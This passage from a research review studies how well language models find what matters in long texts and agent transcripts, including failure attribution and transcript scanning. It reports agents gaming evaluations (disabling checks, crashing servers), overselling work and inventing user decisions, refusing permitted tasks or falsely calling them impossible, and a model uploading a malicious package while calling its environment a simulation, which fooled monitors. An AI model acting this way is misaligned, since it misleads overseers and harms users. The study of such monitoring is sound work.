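The researchers got better results when they had the model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each was in the note. This turns a search for something missing into a series of lookups. They tried this both as a chain of separate requests, which flagged a note if any critical fact was absent, and as a single request with extended reasoning.

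| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges that give scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate requests | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Giving an ordinary judge a list of the facts accounted for only part of the improvement. When the judge was still asked for one overall score, the list raised its success rate on pairs of notes from 57% to 63%. Asking for a verdict on each fact raised the rate to 79%.

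The way the verdicts were combined also affected how many omissions were caught. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing allergy barely changes the average. In a smaller test, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cutoff based on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

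That rule requires the model to identify the critical facts, and models did not do this consistently on their own. When two leading models graded the importance of the same facts without written criteria, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.18). A different pair of models reached a kappa of 0.66 with written criteria.

Both methods still missed most omissions. They did especially badly when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. One method flagged none of the 57 such notes and the other flagged four, although these notes had lost the least information. On notes from commercial products, the false alarm rate rose to 22% for the separate requests and 44% for the single request. After Fox and colleagues adjusted its threshold, the single request caught 32% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

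The method also needs a transcript to supply the list of facts. A buyer has no equivalent record of what a company's files should contain, and a checklist would cover only the gaps someone had anticipated.

### Which causes have researchers separated?

Researchers have best isolated the effect of competition from surrounding text, because they can swap one filler for another while keeping the text's length and the answer's position the same. They can also isolate position by moving a passage within the same text, but the result depends so much on the filler that no single figure describes how much a middle position hurts performance. AbsenceBench separates noticing a gap from finding a passage by giving the model both a complete copy and one with lines missing, so the model only has to compare them.

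It is still hard to separate the effect of a text's length from the effect of the material added to lengthen it. Hidden filler and blank space are unusual inputs, while ordinary text may compete with the answer. In Liu's longer texts, it is also hard to separate the effect of competing information from the effect of contradictory information. No experiment has established whether models overlook omissions because of how attention works or because an open question like "is anything missing?" gives them too little to check.

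This uncertainty also applies to the clearest evidence that models underweight facts they can find. Liu and Liu lengthened company filings with unrelated accounting and legal text, and the risk's influence weakened. Their experiment does not show whether the length of the added text or its content was responsible. The content may have drawn the model's attention away from the risk. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of text about gardening would help to separate the two explanations. If the risk kept its influence, the accounting and legal content would be the more likely cause.

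## Can models find what matters in a long agent transcript?

Some of the longest texts that people ask models to review are records of other models' work. An AI agent is a model that works on a task in a loop, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The software around the agent saves a step-by-step record of its work, called a transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a transcript usually contains: the instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, the tools' results, and details such as times and error codes. Some transcripts also include the agent's written reasoning and whether it passed the task.

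A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research organization that builds software for analyzing them. One test of an agent can produce hundreds of transcripts. In Dubois and colleagues' main example, agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens allowed per attempt. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes such transcripts as too large for experts to review consistently.

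Wynne and Ududec (2025) point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the same model could solve more tasks with a better setup. An agent that failed because the problem was too hard gets the same score as one that failed because a tool was broken. Evaluators therefore increasingly ask another model to read the transcripts and report what happened.

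### The decisive step

When an agent fails, its developers usually want to find the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose error caused the failure.

Suppose a team of agents has to work out how much profit a company made from its largest customer in 2025. The customer spent 60 that year, and a quarter of that was profit, so the right answer is 15. The transcript looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
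|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the profit from the largest customer in 2025 |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the sales file for 2024 |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports that the customer spent 48 |
| 4 | Analyst | Runs a calculation, which fails with an error message |
| 5 | Analyst | Corrects the calculation and gets a profit of 12 |
| 6 | Writer | Gives the answer as 12 |

Step 2 is decisive because the answer would have been 15 if the researcher had opened the right file and the other agents had continued from there. The analyst corrected the error in step 4, so it had no effect on the answer, even though it looks like the most obvious failure. Steps 3, 5 and 6 contain wrong numbers only because of the mistake in step 2.

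Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, turn this idea into a formal test. Let $o^*$ be the right answer, and let $f(t)$ be the answer that the team would reach if someone corrected step $t$, left the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adapt. When a single correction is enough, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{step } t \text{ is a mistake and } f(t) = o^*\}$$

The minimum matters because correcting step 3 to report 60 would also give the right answer. Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the analyst had also used the wrong profit margin, correcting only one of the two mistakes would still give a wrong answer, so Rafi and colleagues look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would fix the result.

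The decisive step is like a decision-relevant fact because the importance of each depends on its effect on the result, not on how much attention the passage attracts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step slightly differently, because it also considers whose job it was to catch the mistake. If the team had included a checker who approved the figure from 2024, the checker's step would be the decisive one under this definition, because the team could still have recovered until then. People can therefore disagree about which step was decisive even when they agree about what happened.

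Papers usually report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts for which the model names exactly the right step. Agent accuracy is the share for which the step it names belongs to the right agent. A model that named step 3 in the example would be wrong about the step but right about the agent, because the researcher took both step 3 and the right step.

A tester can also accept answers close to the correct step, such as those within one step of it, so that step 3 would count when the correct answer is step 2. This is reasonable if a developer will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it also makes random guesses more likely to count as correct. In a transcript of six steps, a random guess has a 17% chance of being exactly right and a 50% chance of being within one step of step 2. In a transcript of 29 steps, the same tolerance raises the chance only from about 3% to 10%.

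### How often models find it

In early 2025, models were poor at finding errors in agent transcripts. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 transcripts of agents that searched for information or fixed software bugs. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that required it to identify both the type and location of an error correctly. Some transcripts were too long for the models to read in full.

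TRAIL mainly tests whether a model can spot errors, not whether it can judge which ones mattered. The transcripts contained almost six errors each on average, and the model had to find all of them. In one transcript, an agent printed the first 20 characters of a list instead of the first 20 entries, which the annotators rated as low impact. In another step, an agent printed a task instead of passing it to the agent that was supposed to do it, which they rated as high impact. Gemini's score of 11% doesn't show whether it was better at finding the serious errors than the trivial ones.

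In the Who&When benchmark, also from 2025, a model has to identify only the decisive step. The 184 transcripts of failed runs are in two groups, which average 9 and 29 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) has the most recent results, from tests of five commercial models.

| Model | Short transcripts: right agent | Short: right step | Long transcripts: right agent | Long: right step |
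|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

All five models did far better than guessing, which would find the decisive step about 11% of the time in a transcript of 9 steps and 3% in one of 29. But even the best model missed it in almost half of the short transcripts and most of the long ones. In the long transcripts, Claude Opus 5 usually identified the agent at fault but not the step where it went wrong. Developers could use its answers to decide which agent to look at, but they would still have to read that agent's steps.

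The differences between the models mean very little. Judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues scored 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long ones by a single transcript. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's step accuracy on long transcripts like these runs from 24% to 58%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

The commercial models found the right step in 25 to 39% of long transcripts, compared with 0 to 11% for the seven small open models, which had at most 7 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the commercial models were only modestly better, but these figures suggest a large gap. Larger models weren't consistently better among the small ones, but capability clearly matters across the whole range.

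### What helps

A better procedure can partly make up for a weaker model. Rafi and colleagues' system, FALAT, first has a model write down how the task should go without seeing the intermediate steps, to keep the agents' mistaken assumptions from influencing the review. The system then summarizes the transcript in sections and picks out suspicious steps. It labels how these steps relate, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. Finally, it judges whether correcting each of the three steps most likely to be at fault would have led to the right answer.

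In the invented transcript, this procedure should rule out the failed calculation in step 4, because step 5 corrected it. It should also trace the wrong numbers in steps 3, 5 and 6 back to the file opened in step 2.

On Who&When, FALAT found the right step in 46.0% of short transcripts and 29.1% of long ones. The best earlier system it was compared with found 37.3% and 17.0% using the same open models. A few months later, the commercial models achieved scores similar to FALAT's with a plain prompt, so some of the benefit of an elaborate procedure may disappear as models improve. Those newer models might also benefit from FALAT, but nobody has published a test of this.

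Models score low on Who&When partly because its transcripts leave out information. They contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of cases, even a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from such a record.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains records of 220 failed runs of three agent systems, including the inputs, the tool results and a description of each system. Given the full record, the paper's standard method identified the agent responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the system description, it did so 54% and 17% of the time. A longer transcript can therefore be easier to diagnose if the added text helps explain what went wrong.

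Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of reading the same transcripts.

| How the model read the transcript | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| One step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Looking up parts as needed | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Looking up parts, then rerunning the agents to check | 66.7% | 33.3% |

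*In each case, the model also had the right answer to the original task.*

Repeated halving did worst, probably because a single wrong choice loses the decisive step. Narrowing down 30 steps takes about five choices, so a model that was right 80% of the time on each choice would reach the right step only about 33% of the time. An agent's early mistake may also look harmless until its consequences appear in the other half of the transcript.

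Rerunning the agents is the most direct test of whether a step was decisive, because the tester can change the step and see what happens. It raised step accuracy by only 3 points, or about seven transcripts. Knowing the right answer to the original task helped about as much. The method that looked up parts of the transcript as needed found the right step 30.3% of the time with the answer and 26.1% without it. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

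### Why later steps get the blame

The first mistake in a transcript often looks ordinary, and the error messages and failed attempts to recover come later. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one Who&When transcript, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the later steps trying to recover, so a reader who looks for the clearest sign of trouble will probably pick one of those steps instead of step 12.

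Their method, SOAP, gives each step a score based on how far a model's internal representation of it departs from the patterns in other failed transcripts. It then gives earlier steps some of the blame for what followed. If $S_i$ is the original score of step $i$, the new score is

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each one draws on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. SOAP estimates the weights from the model's attention.

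Suppose a wrong click scores 3, a failed attempt to recover scores 4, and the final answer scores 1. By these scores alone, the failed attempt looks like the cause. Now suppose that the failed attempt draws entirely on the click, with a weight of 1, while the final answer draws equally on both earlier steps, with weights of 0.5. For the click,

$$B = \frac{1 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 0.5} = 3$$

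With $\gamma = 1$, the click's new score is 6. Only the final answer follows the failed attempt, so the attempt's new score is 4 + 1 = 5. The method correctly identifies the click as the step at fault.

Using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, SOAP found the right step in 48% of Who&When's short transcripts and 34% of its long ones. The best competing method with the same model found it in 40% and 22%. But on one of the two TraceElephant systems tested, SOAP scored 23%, while another method using GPT-4o scored 28%. SOAP also needs access to a model's internal activity, though not necessarily that of the model that ran the agents.

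Zheng and colleagues argue that small models often contain the information needed to find the decisive step but don't use it when they answer. They trained a simple classifier to find the step from a model's internal activity. Using Qwen2.5-7B's activity, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of prompting the same model. This resembles Liu and Liu's finding that a model can process a risk in a company filing without the risk affecting its final judgment.

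The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the classifier learned from transcripts with the decisive step marked and the prompted model did not. The classifier might have learned simple regularities, such as where in a transcript mistakes tend to occur, instead of detecting something the model had inferred. This is more plausible because a classifier on a model with only half a billion parameters was right 37% of the time.

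The researchers also found parts of the attention system that tended to focus on the decisive step and strengthened their effect on the answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 14% to 30% on short transcripts, so at least some of the information was usable. On long transcripts, the model got only one more answer right out of 28.

### Searching through thousands of transcripts

In tests of the decisive step, the model is told that the agents failed and that there is one mistake to find. But someone evaluating an agent often has thousands of transcripts and doesn't know which ones contain anything important.

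Transluce built Docent to find what matters in agent transcripts. The software uses language models to summarize transcripts, group them and search them for a described behavior. On InterCode, a test of hacking skills, it found that GPT-4o had tried to use software packages that weren't installed. When Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, which confirms that the problem was real. A reviewer needs to notice facts like this, because anyone using the original score to judge how dangerous the model was would have underestimated the danger.

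In a newer version of Docent, users tell a coding agent what they want to learn, and the agent writes a plan for the analysis. *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes using it to find cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of fixing real software problems. The search took about 15 minutes, and the plan began by selecting 200 successful runs to check.

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with the company Meridian Labs on a similar program, Inspect Scout. It runs "scanners", each of which looks for one kind of event. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples such as agents refusing a task, suspecting they are being tested, or calling a tool that doesn't exist.

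Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the institute, show how to build and check a scanner. Some models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and in a few transcripts the agents declined to take steps they described as too dangerous. The researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that used different words. They then had a model read each full transcript and assign it one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

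A researcher labeled 400 transcripts by hand to check the results. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and it chose the correct category out of the four 99% of the time. These scores are very high, but refusals are relatively easy to recognize, and only one person labeled the transcripts. It's also unclear which model produced the scores, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next.

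While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible. They expanded their definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases, which the original categories had not covered despite almost perfect agreement with the human labels.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, searched its old transcripts for cheating, which is harder to define. CAISI counted an agent as cheating if it solved a task in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

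| Test | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

*Only successful cheating counts.*

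In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check instead. Such a step may be one line among hundreds of legitimate edits. The reviewers also had to determine whether the cheating had worked. According to CAISI, every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret code that proves a challenge is solved, but no guess was right. Those attempts may reveal something about the models, but they didn't affect the scores.

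In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models each read the transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test, examples of what did and didn't count, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. Staff then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

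The reviewing models depended heavily on this extra information. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the models had trouble working out from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them. They also mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, and were much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. Fox and colleagues similarly found that a list of expected facts made omissions in medical notes easier to detect. In ordinary use, there may be no intended solution to compare with.

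Because staff checked the cases that the models flagged, false accusations are unlikely to have inflated the percentages. But the percentages leave out any cheating that all the reviewers missed, so CAISI presents them as lower bounds.

### When serious cases are rare

A model can classify most transcripts correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a serious problem, and a model flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It flags 16 transcripts with a serious problem and about 200 without one, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

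In general, if a share $p$ of transcripts is serious, the model has recall $r$, and it flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When serious cases are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. With perfect recall, it would rise only from 7% to 9%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| False alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are real |
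|---|---|---|
| 2% | 216 | 7% |
| 0.2% | 36 | 44% |
| 0.02% | 18 | 89% |

A precision of 7% may still be good enough. If a person needs half an hour to check a transcript, checking 216 flags takes 108 hours, while reading all 10,000 transcripts would take 5,000 hours. CAISI deliberately made its early reviewers too sensitive because staff could discard false alarms but would never see the cases the models missed.

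Adding a second model can cut the false alarms further. If it had the same error rates as the first model and its mistakes were independent, it would keep about 13 of the 16 real cases and only 4 of the 200 false ones. Precision would rise to 76%, but the two models together would miss about 7 serious cases instead of 4. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the second one would probably remove fewer false alarms.

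Missed cases are much harder to measure than false alarms. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the transcripts that the model didn't flag. That works for common behaviors, but in this example only 4 of the 9,784 unflagged transcripts are serious. A random sample of 500 would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence of high recall.

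Recall may also depend on transcript length, which Dubois and colleagues list as an open question. In May 2026, researchers reported that frontier models reviewing coding sessions missed harmful actions more often in longer sessions. Recall measured on short transcripts is therefore likely to be higher than recall on long ones.

The frequency of a rare problem is also hard to estimate. In Transluce's 2026 study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 read thousands of coding sessions, including real ones from a public collection. Among other things, it checked whether the agent had oversold its work by leading the user to believe that the work was more complete or better tested than it was. Opus 5 found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

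Examples in the instructions for Opus 5 show how much judgment this takes. In one example of severe overselling, an agent asked the user 16 questions about a project, but a broken tool returned only empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them as a record for other agents to follow. In a milder example, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working" even though it couldn't log in to see the page. Both agents made claims without evidence, but only the invented decisions could have misdirected a whole project.

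Transluce reviewed severe cases from 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small human-labeled set, and rewrote the instructions several times. It also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but even a low error rate matters when a behavior is rare. If Opus 5 had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions as severe, more than half of the 1.8% would be false alarms. The estimate also depends on whose sessions are included. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rate of severe overselling was 0.1%.

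Transluce found it harder to catch what an agent had left out than what it had done wrong. For example, an agent might say its work is ready to merge without having started a required review. No single step contains the mistake, so the model reading the transcript has to check all of it to confirm that the review never happened.

Anthropic faced a far more extreme version of the base-rate problem in 2026. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It missed a fourth because it left out another set of transcripts with internet access, not because of an error in judging the transcripts it covered.

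The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents, across seven transcripts, and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, it would have raised about 90 false alarms alongside the seven real cases.

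The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed nothing. Even if those four were typical, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four before it designed the larger search, which may have made them easier to find.

The most serious incident shows that a reviewer can see the important evidence and still misjudge it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its environment as a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitoring models that read an agent's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident because they accepted this description. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, they were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. A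 reviewer might therefore do better by judging the tool results before reading the agent's explanation of them, but it would then need to read the whole transcript to notice anything the agent had failed to do.

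## How can a test of this ability be made valid?

Tests of judgment are harder to build than lookup tests because the right answer is less obvious. If a reviewing model names a step in a transcript that doesn't match the answer key, either the model or the key may be wrong. A model can also pass or fail for reasons unrelated to recognizing what matters.

### Who decides what matters?

Most tests that use agent transcripts accept one step per transcript as the correct answer, which annotators choose by discussion. This makes scoring simple but doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. According to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the three people who labeled the Who&When transcripts spent 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15 to 30% of cases. Chen and colleagues also had three annotators, who checked one another's labels and discussed conflicts until their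 labels were consistent.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, which keeps the disagreement between its expert annotators. Three experts independently read 289 transcripts, mostly of failed runs, and marked every step they considered a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

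The answer key ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and nDCG measures how well a model's ranking matches that key. On the longer transcripts, which averaged 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter ones, which averaged 8 steps, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. The paper concludes that models did badly on Who&When because it accepts only one answer, not because they lacked ability. That conclusion is too strong, because nDCG gives partial credit and Who&When's step accuracy does not, so the scores aren't comparable.

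The experts may also have disagreed about whether an action was correct, rather than how much it mattered. Their instructions were to judge whether each action was correct and to mark every repetition of the same mistake. An obvious but harmless slip could therefore get three votes, while a subtle mistake that ruined the result got one.

People agree much more about whether an agent succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 89 to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. A tester can use this agreement by measuring how much each step changed the chance of success.

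Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs. They restarted the agent many times from different points in its own run. If $V_t$ is the agent's chance of success when it continues from the end of step $t$, the loss at that step is

$$V_{t-1} - V_t$$

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read each transcript and tried to name the first mistake. The chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. A human annotator did only a little better. Of the annotator's steps, the researchers tested 10, and the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of them.

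These figures don't show that the models' answers were wrong, because the first mistake may not be the one that most reduced the agent's chance of success. A mistake also causes no measured loss if the agent would nearly always have made it at that point, because its chance of success beforehand already allows for the mistake. The measurements were still useful, because when the researchers used them to choose where to abandon a run and start again, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

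A computed answer can still be uncertain. The method needed an average of 331 restarts per transcript, and even then it identified the exact decisive step in only 28% of simulated trials, partly because most of the failures were gradual.

A decision with known payoffs avoids this problem. For the company purchase, arithmetic gives the right answer as long as the buyer's options and aims are fixed. Arithmetic can't determine what a general summary should include, so a tester should keep several people's views for that task, as MP-Bench does.

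### Facts that stand out

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much easier a needle is to find when it doesn't belong in the text. It uses LongBioBench, a set of questions about invented people. In the normal version, other biographies surround the one that contains the answer. In another version, the Paul Graham essays from Kamradt's needle test surround it.

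Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a small open model, did better when the biography was among essays than when it was among other biographies. The gap was 7.9% for simple retrieval but 28.3% and 88.9% for two harder tasks. Some of the gap probably arises because the other biographies contain birthdays and hobbies that a model could confuse with the right ones. Even so, putting a contract clause among essays would make it much too easy to find.

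An invented fact can fit the style of a text but contradict its contents, so Liu and Liu checked each invented risk against the company's financial statements, notes, legal proceedings and audit report. A tester can instead remove a real fact, but the edit itself might affect the model. When Liu and Liu replaced an unrelated passage of the same length, the sell probability moved by only 0.1 points. They also asked the model about each real disclosure after removing it, since a correct answer would mean the model knew the fact from training or had found it elsewhere in the report.

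Changing a few words is often simpler than adding a paragraph. In *SpecRead*, Huang and Liu (2026) altered single numbers and rules in the documentation of computer chips, and made sure the altered sentences were fluent so they wouldn't look edited. They also planted errors in the chips' code, and kept only those that changed a chip's behavior in a simulation. This check matters because an edit that looks serious may have no effect.

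### Reading, expertise and judgment

A model that makes the wrong decision about a long file might make the same mistake about a short one, so the tester needs a short version with the same relevant facts. On LongBioBench, almost all models were nearly perfect on most tasks at 2,000 tokens, so their lower scores on longer texts were mainly due to the added text. Two models also failed to answer the questions without the biographies, so they weren't relying on prior knowledge.

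Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, turned this comparison into a score. If $B$ is a model's average score on short texts and $S_\ell$ is its score at length $\ell$, the relative change is

$$\frac{S_\ell - B}{B}$$

| Model | Short texts | Long texts | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | -31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | -17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | -29% |

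*Short texts have 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and long ones 8,000 to 128,000.*

Llama-3.1-8B handled the extra length best, although Qwen still had the highest score on long texts. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B lost a smaller share of its score than Qwen, but only because it started with a lower score. A tester should report the scores with and without the extra length, as well as the change between them.

A direct question can show whether the model could read the relevant fact. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) uses two questions about the same log of people joining and leaving projects. One is about what happened on a particular day, and the other is about which projects a person belongs to at the end. A model that gets only the first right can find entries but has trouble combining them.

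In the company test, the direct question should come in a separate conversation, because answering it first could change the decision, as it did in Liu and Liu's experiment.

A model could also quote the clause perfectly without understanding what it means for a buyer. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, controls for missing knowledge by asking models and human experts each question twice, the second time with background information. A tester could do the same with a short guide to buying companies. The guide would have to cover loans, lawsuits and many other subjects, because a guide to change-of-ownership clauses alone would reveal the answer.

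Some models may be unable to do the task with a text of any length. Before interpreting a model's results on long filings, Liu and Liu required it to rank seven versions of each risk by severity in a short filing. They excluded one model that couldn't do this.

### False alarms

Ministral-3B, a small model, flagged all 171 passages in which Huang and Liu had planted a contradiction. It also flagged 21 of 41 passages that looked suspicious but were correct. Balanced accuracy takes both results into account:

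$$\frac{\text{share of faulty passages flagged} + \text{share of sound passages passed}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy here is (100% + 49%) / 2, or about 74%, while a model that flagged everything would get 50%. When the model compared code with its documentation, it flagged all 41 correct pieces of code, and its balanced accuracy was 49.5%. It also helps to check whether the model locates the fault correctly. By a strict standard, Ministral-3B identified the right place in 82 of the 171 passages with a contradiction.

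The correct passages in a test have to be tempting to flag as wrong, or a model can pass them without judgment. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. For each error, they wrote three correct answers. One cited the new standard, and another cited the old standard but for a date before its replacement. The third, a decoy, cited an older standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A model got credit for catching an error only if it gave the right reason.

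In an early trial, one open model flagged almost every old standard, regardless of the date. If the researchers had counted only the errors it caught, it would have looked excellent.

The decoys weren't perfect. Among pairs of standards with nearly identical titles, a replacement usually repeated most of the old summary, while an update usually did not. A model could therefore do well by noticing how similar the summaries were, without working out whether one document had replaced the other. A good decoy would match a real case in everything except whether a replacement had taken place.

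Notes supplied with the documents can also distort the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of 24 errors when it was also given a record that wrongly listed replaced standards as still in force. It caught 23 of the same 24 when given the documents alone. A tester who gives a model a summary or checklist should also run the test without it.

A test that uses agent transcripts can include successful runs as decoys. Shen and colleagues added ten successful runs from each of two agents, and GPT-6 Astra named a mistake in eight of one agent's runs and all ten of the other's. Successful runs can contain mistakes, but no mistake in these runs had caused a failure.

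Serious cases are usually much rarer in real files than in tests, so the false alarm rate is more useful to report than precision. Users can combine the false alarm rate with the base rate in their own files.

### How well would a person do?

A human baseline shows whether a task is reasonable and whether a model's score is good. To make the comparison fair, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model.

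Time is harder to equalize. *LongBench v2* (2024) reports that its human experts answered 40% of questions about long financial reports correctly, in a median of seven minutes. They could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. Nobody can read a long report that quickly, so this baseline measures how well people search under time pressure. It would poorly predict how well a careful lawyer reviews the company's contracts.

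*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, used a more serious human baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the better result became the baseline. This sets a high standard but overstates how well a typical expert would do.

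*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, warns that small groups also give noisy results. It requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited.

The cost grows quickly with the length of the text. A file of 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, which takes more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Each person can read only one version of the company's files, because a second version would reveal what had changed. With 30 people for each of four versions, reading alone would take about 770 hours and cost about $77,000 for one company at $100 an hour.

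Preparing the scoring can also take a lot of time. MP-Bench's annotations took about 346 hours of expert time. One scoring guide in *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of professional writing tasks, took more than ten hours to write.

If the right answer is calculated by arithmetic, people are needed only to check that the task is fair. They could do most of this checking with the short files, which are 2,000 tokens long and take about six minutes to read. A smaller group could read the long files to show whether length makes the task harder for people too.

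### What existing tests provide

None of these six tests meets all five requirements.

| Test | Right answer doesn't depend on opinion | Facts fit the text | Short-text control | False alarms count | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| LongBioBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | In one task | No |
| LongBench v2 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes, but rushed |
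| SpecRead | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MP-Bench | No, but keeps three views | Yes | No | Partly | No separate group |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | One person |

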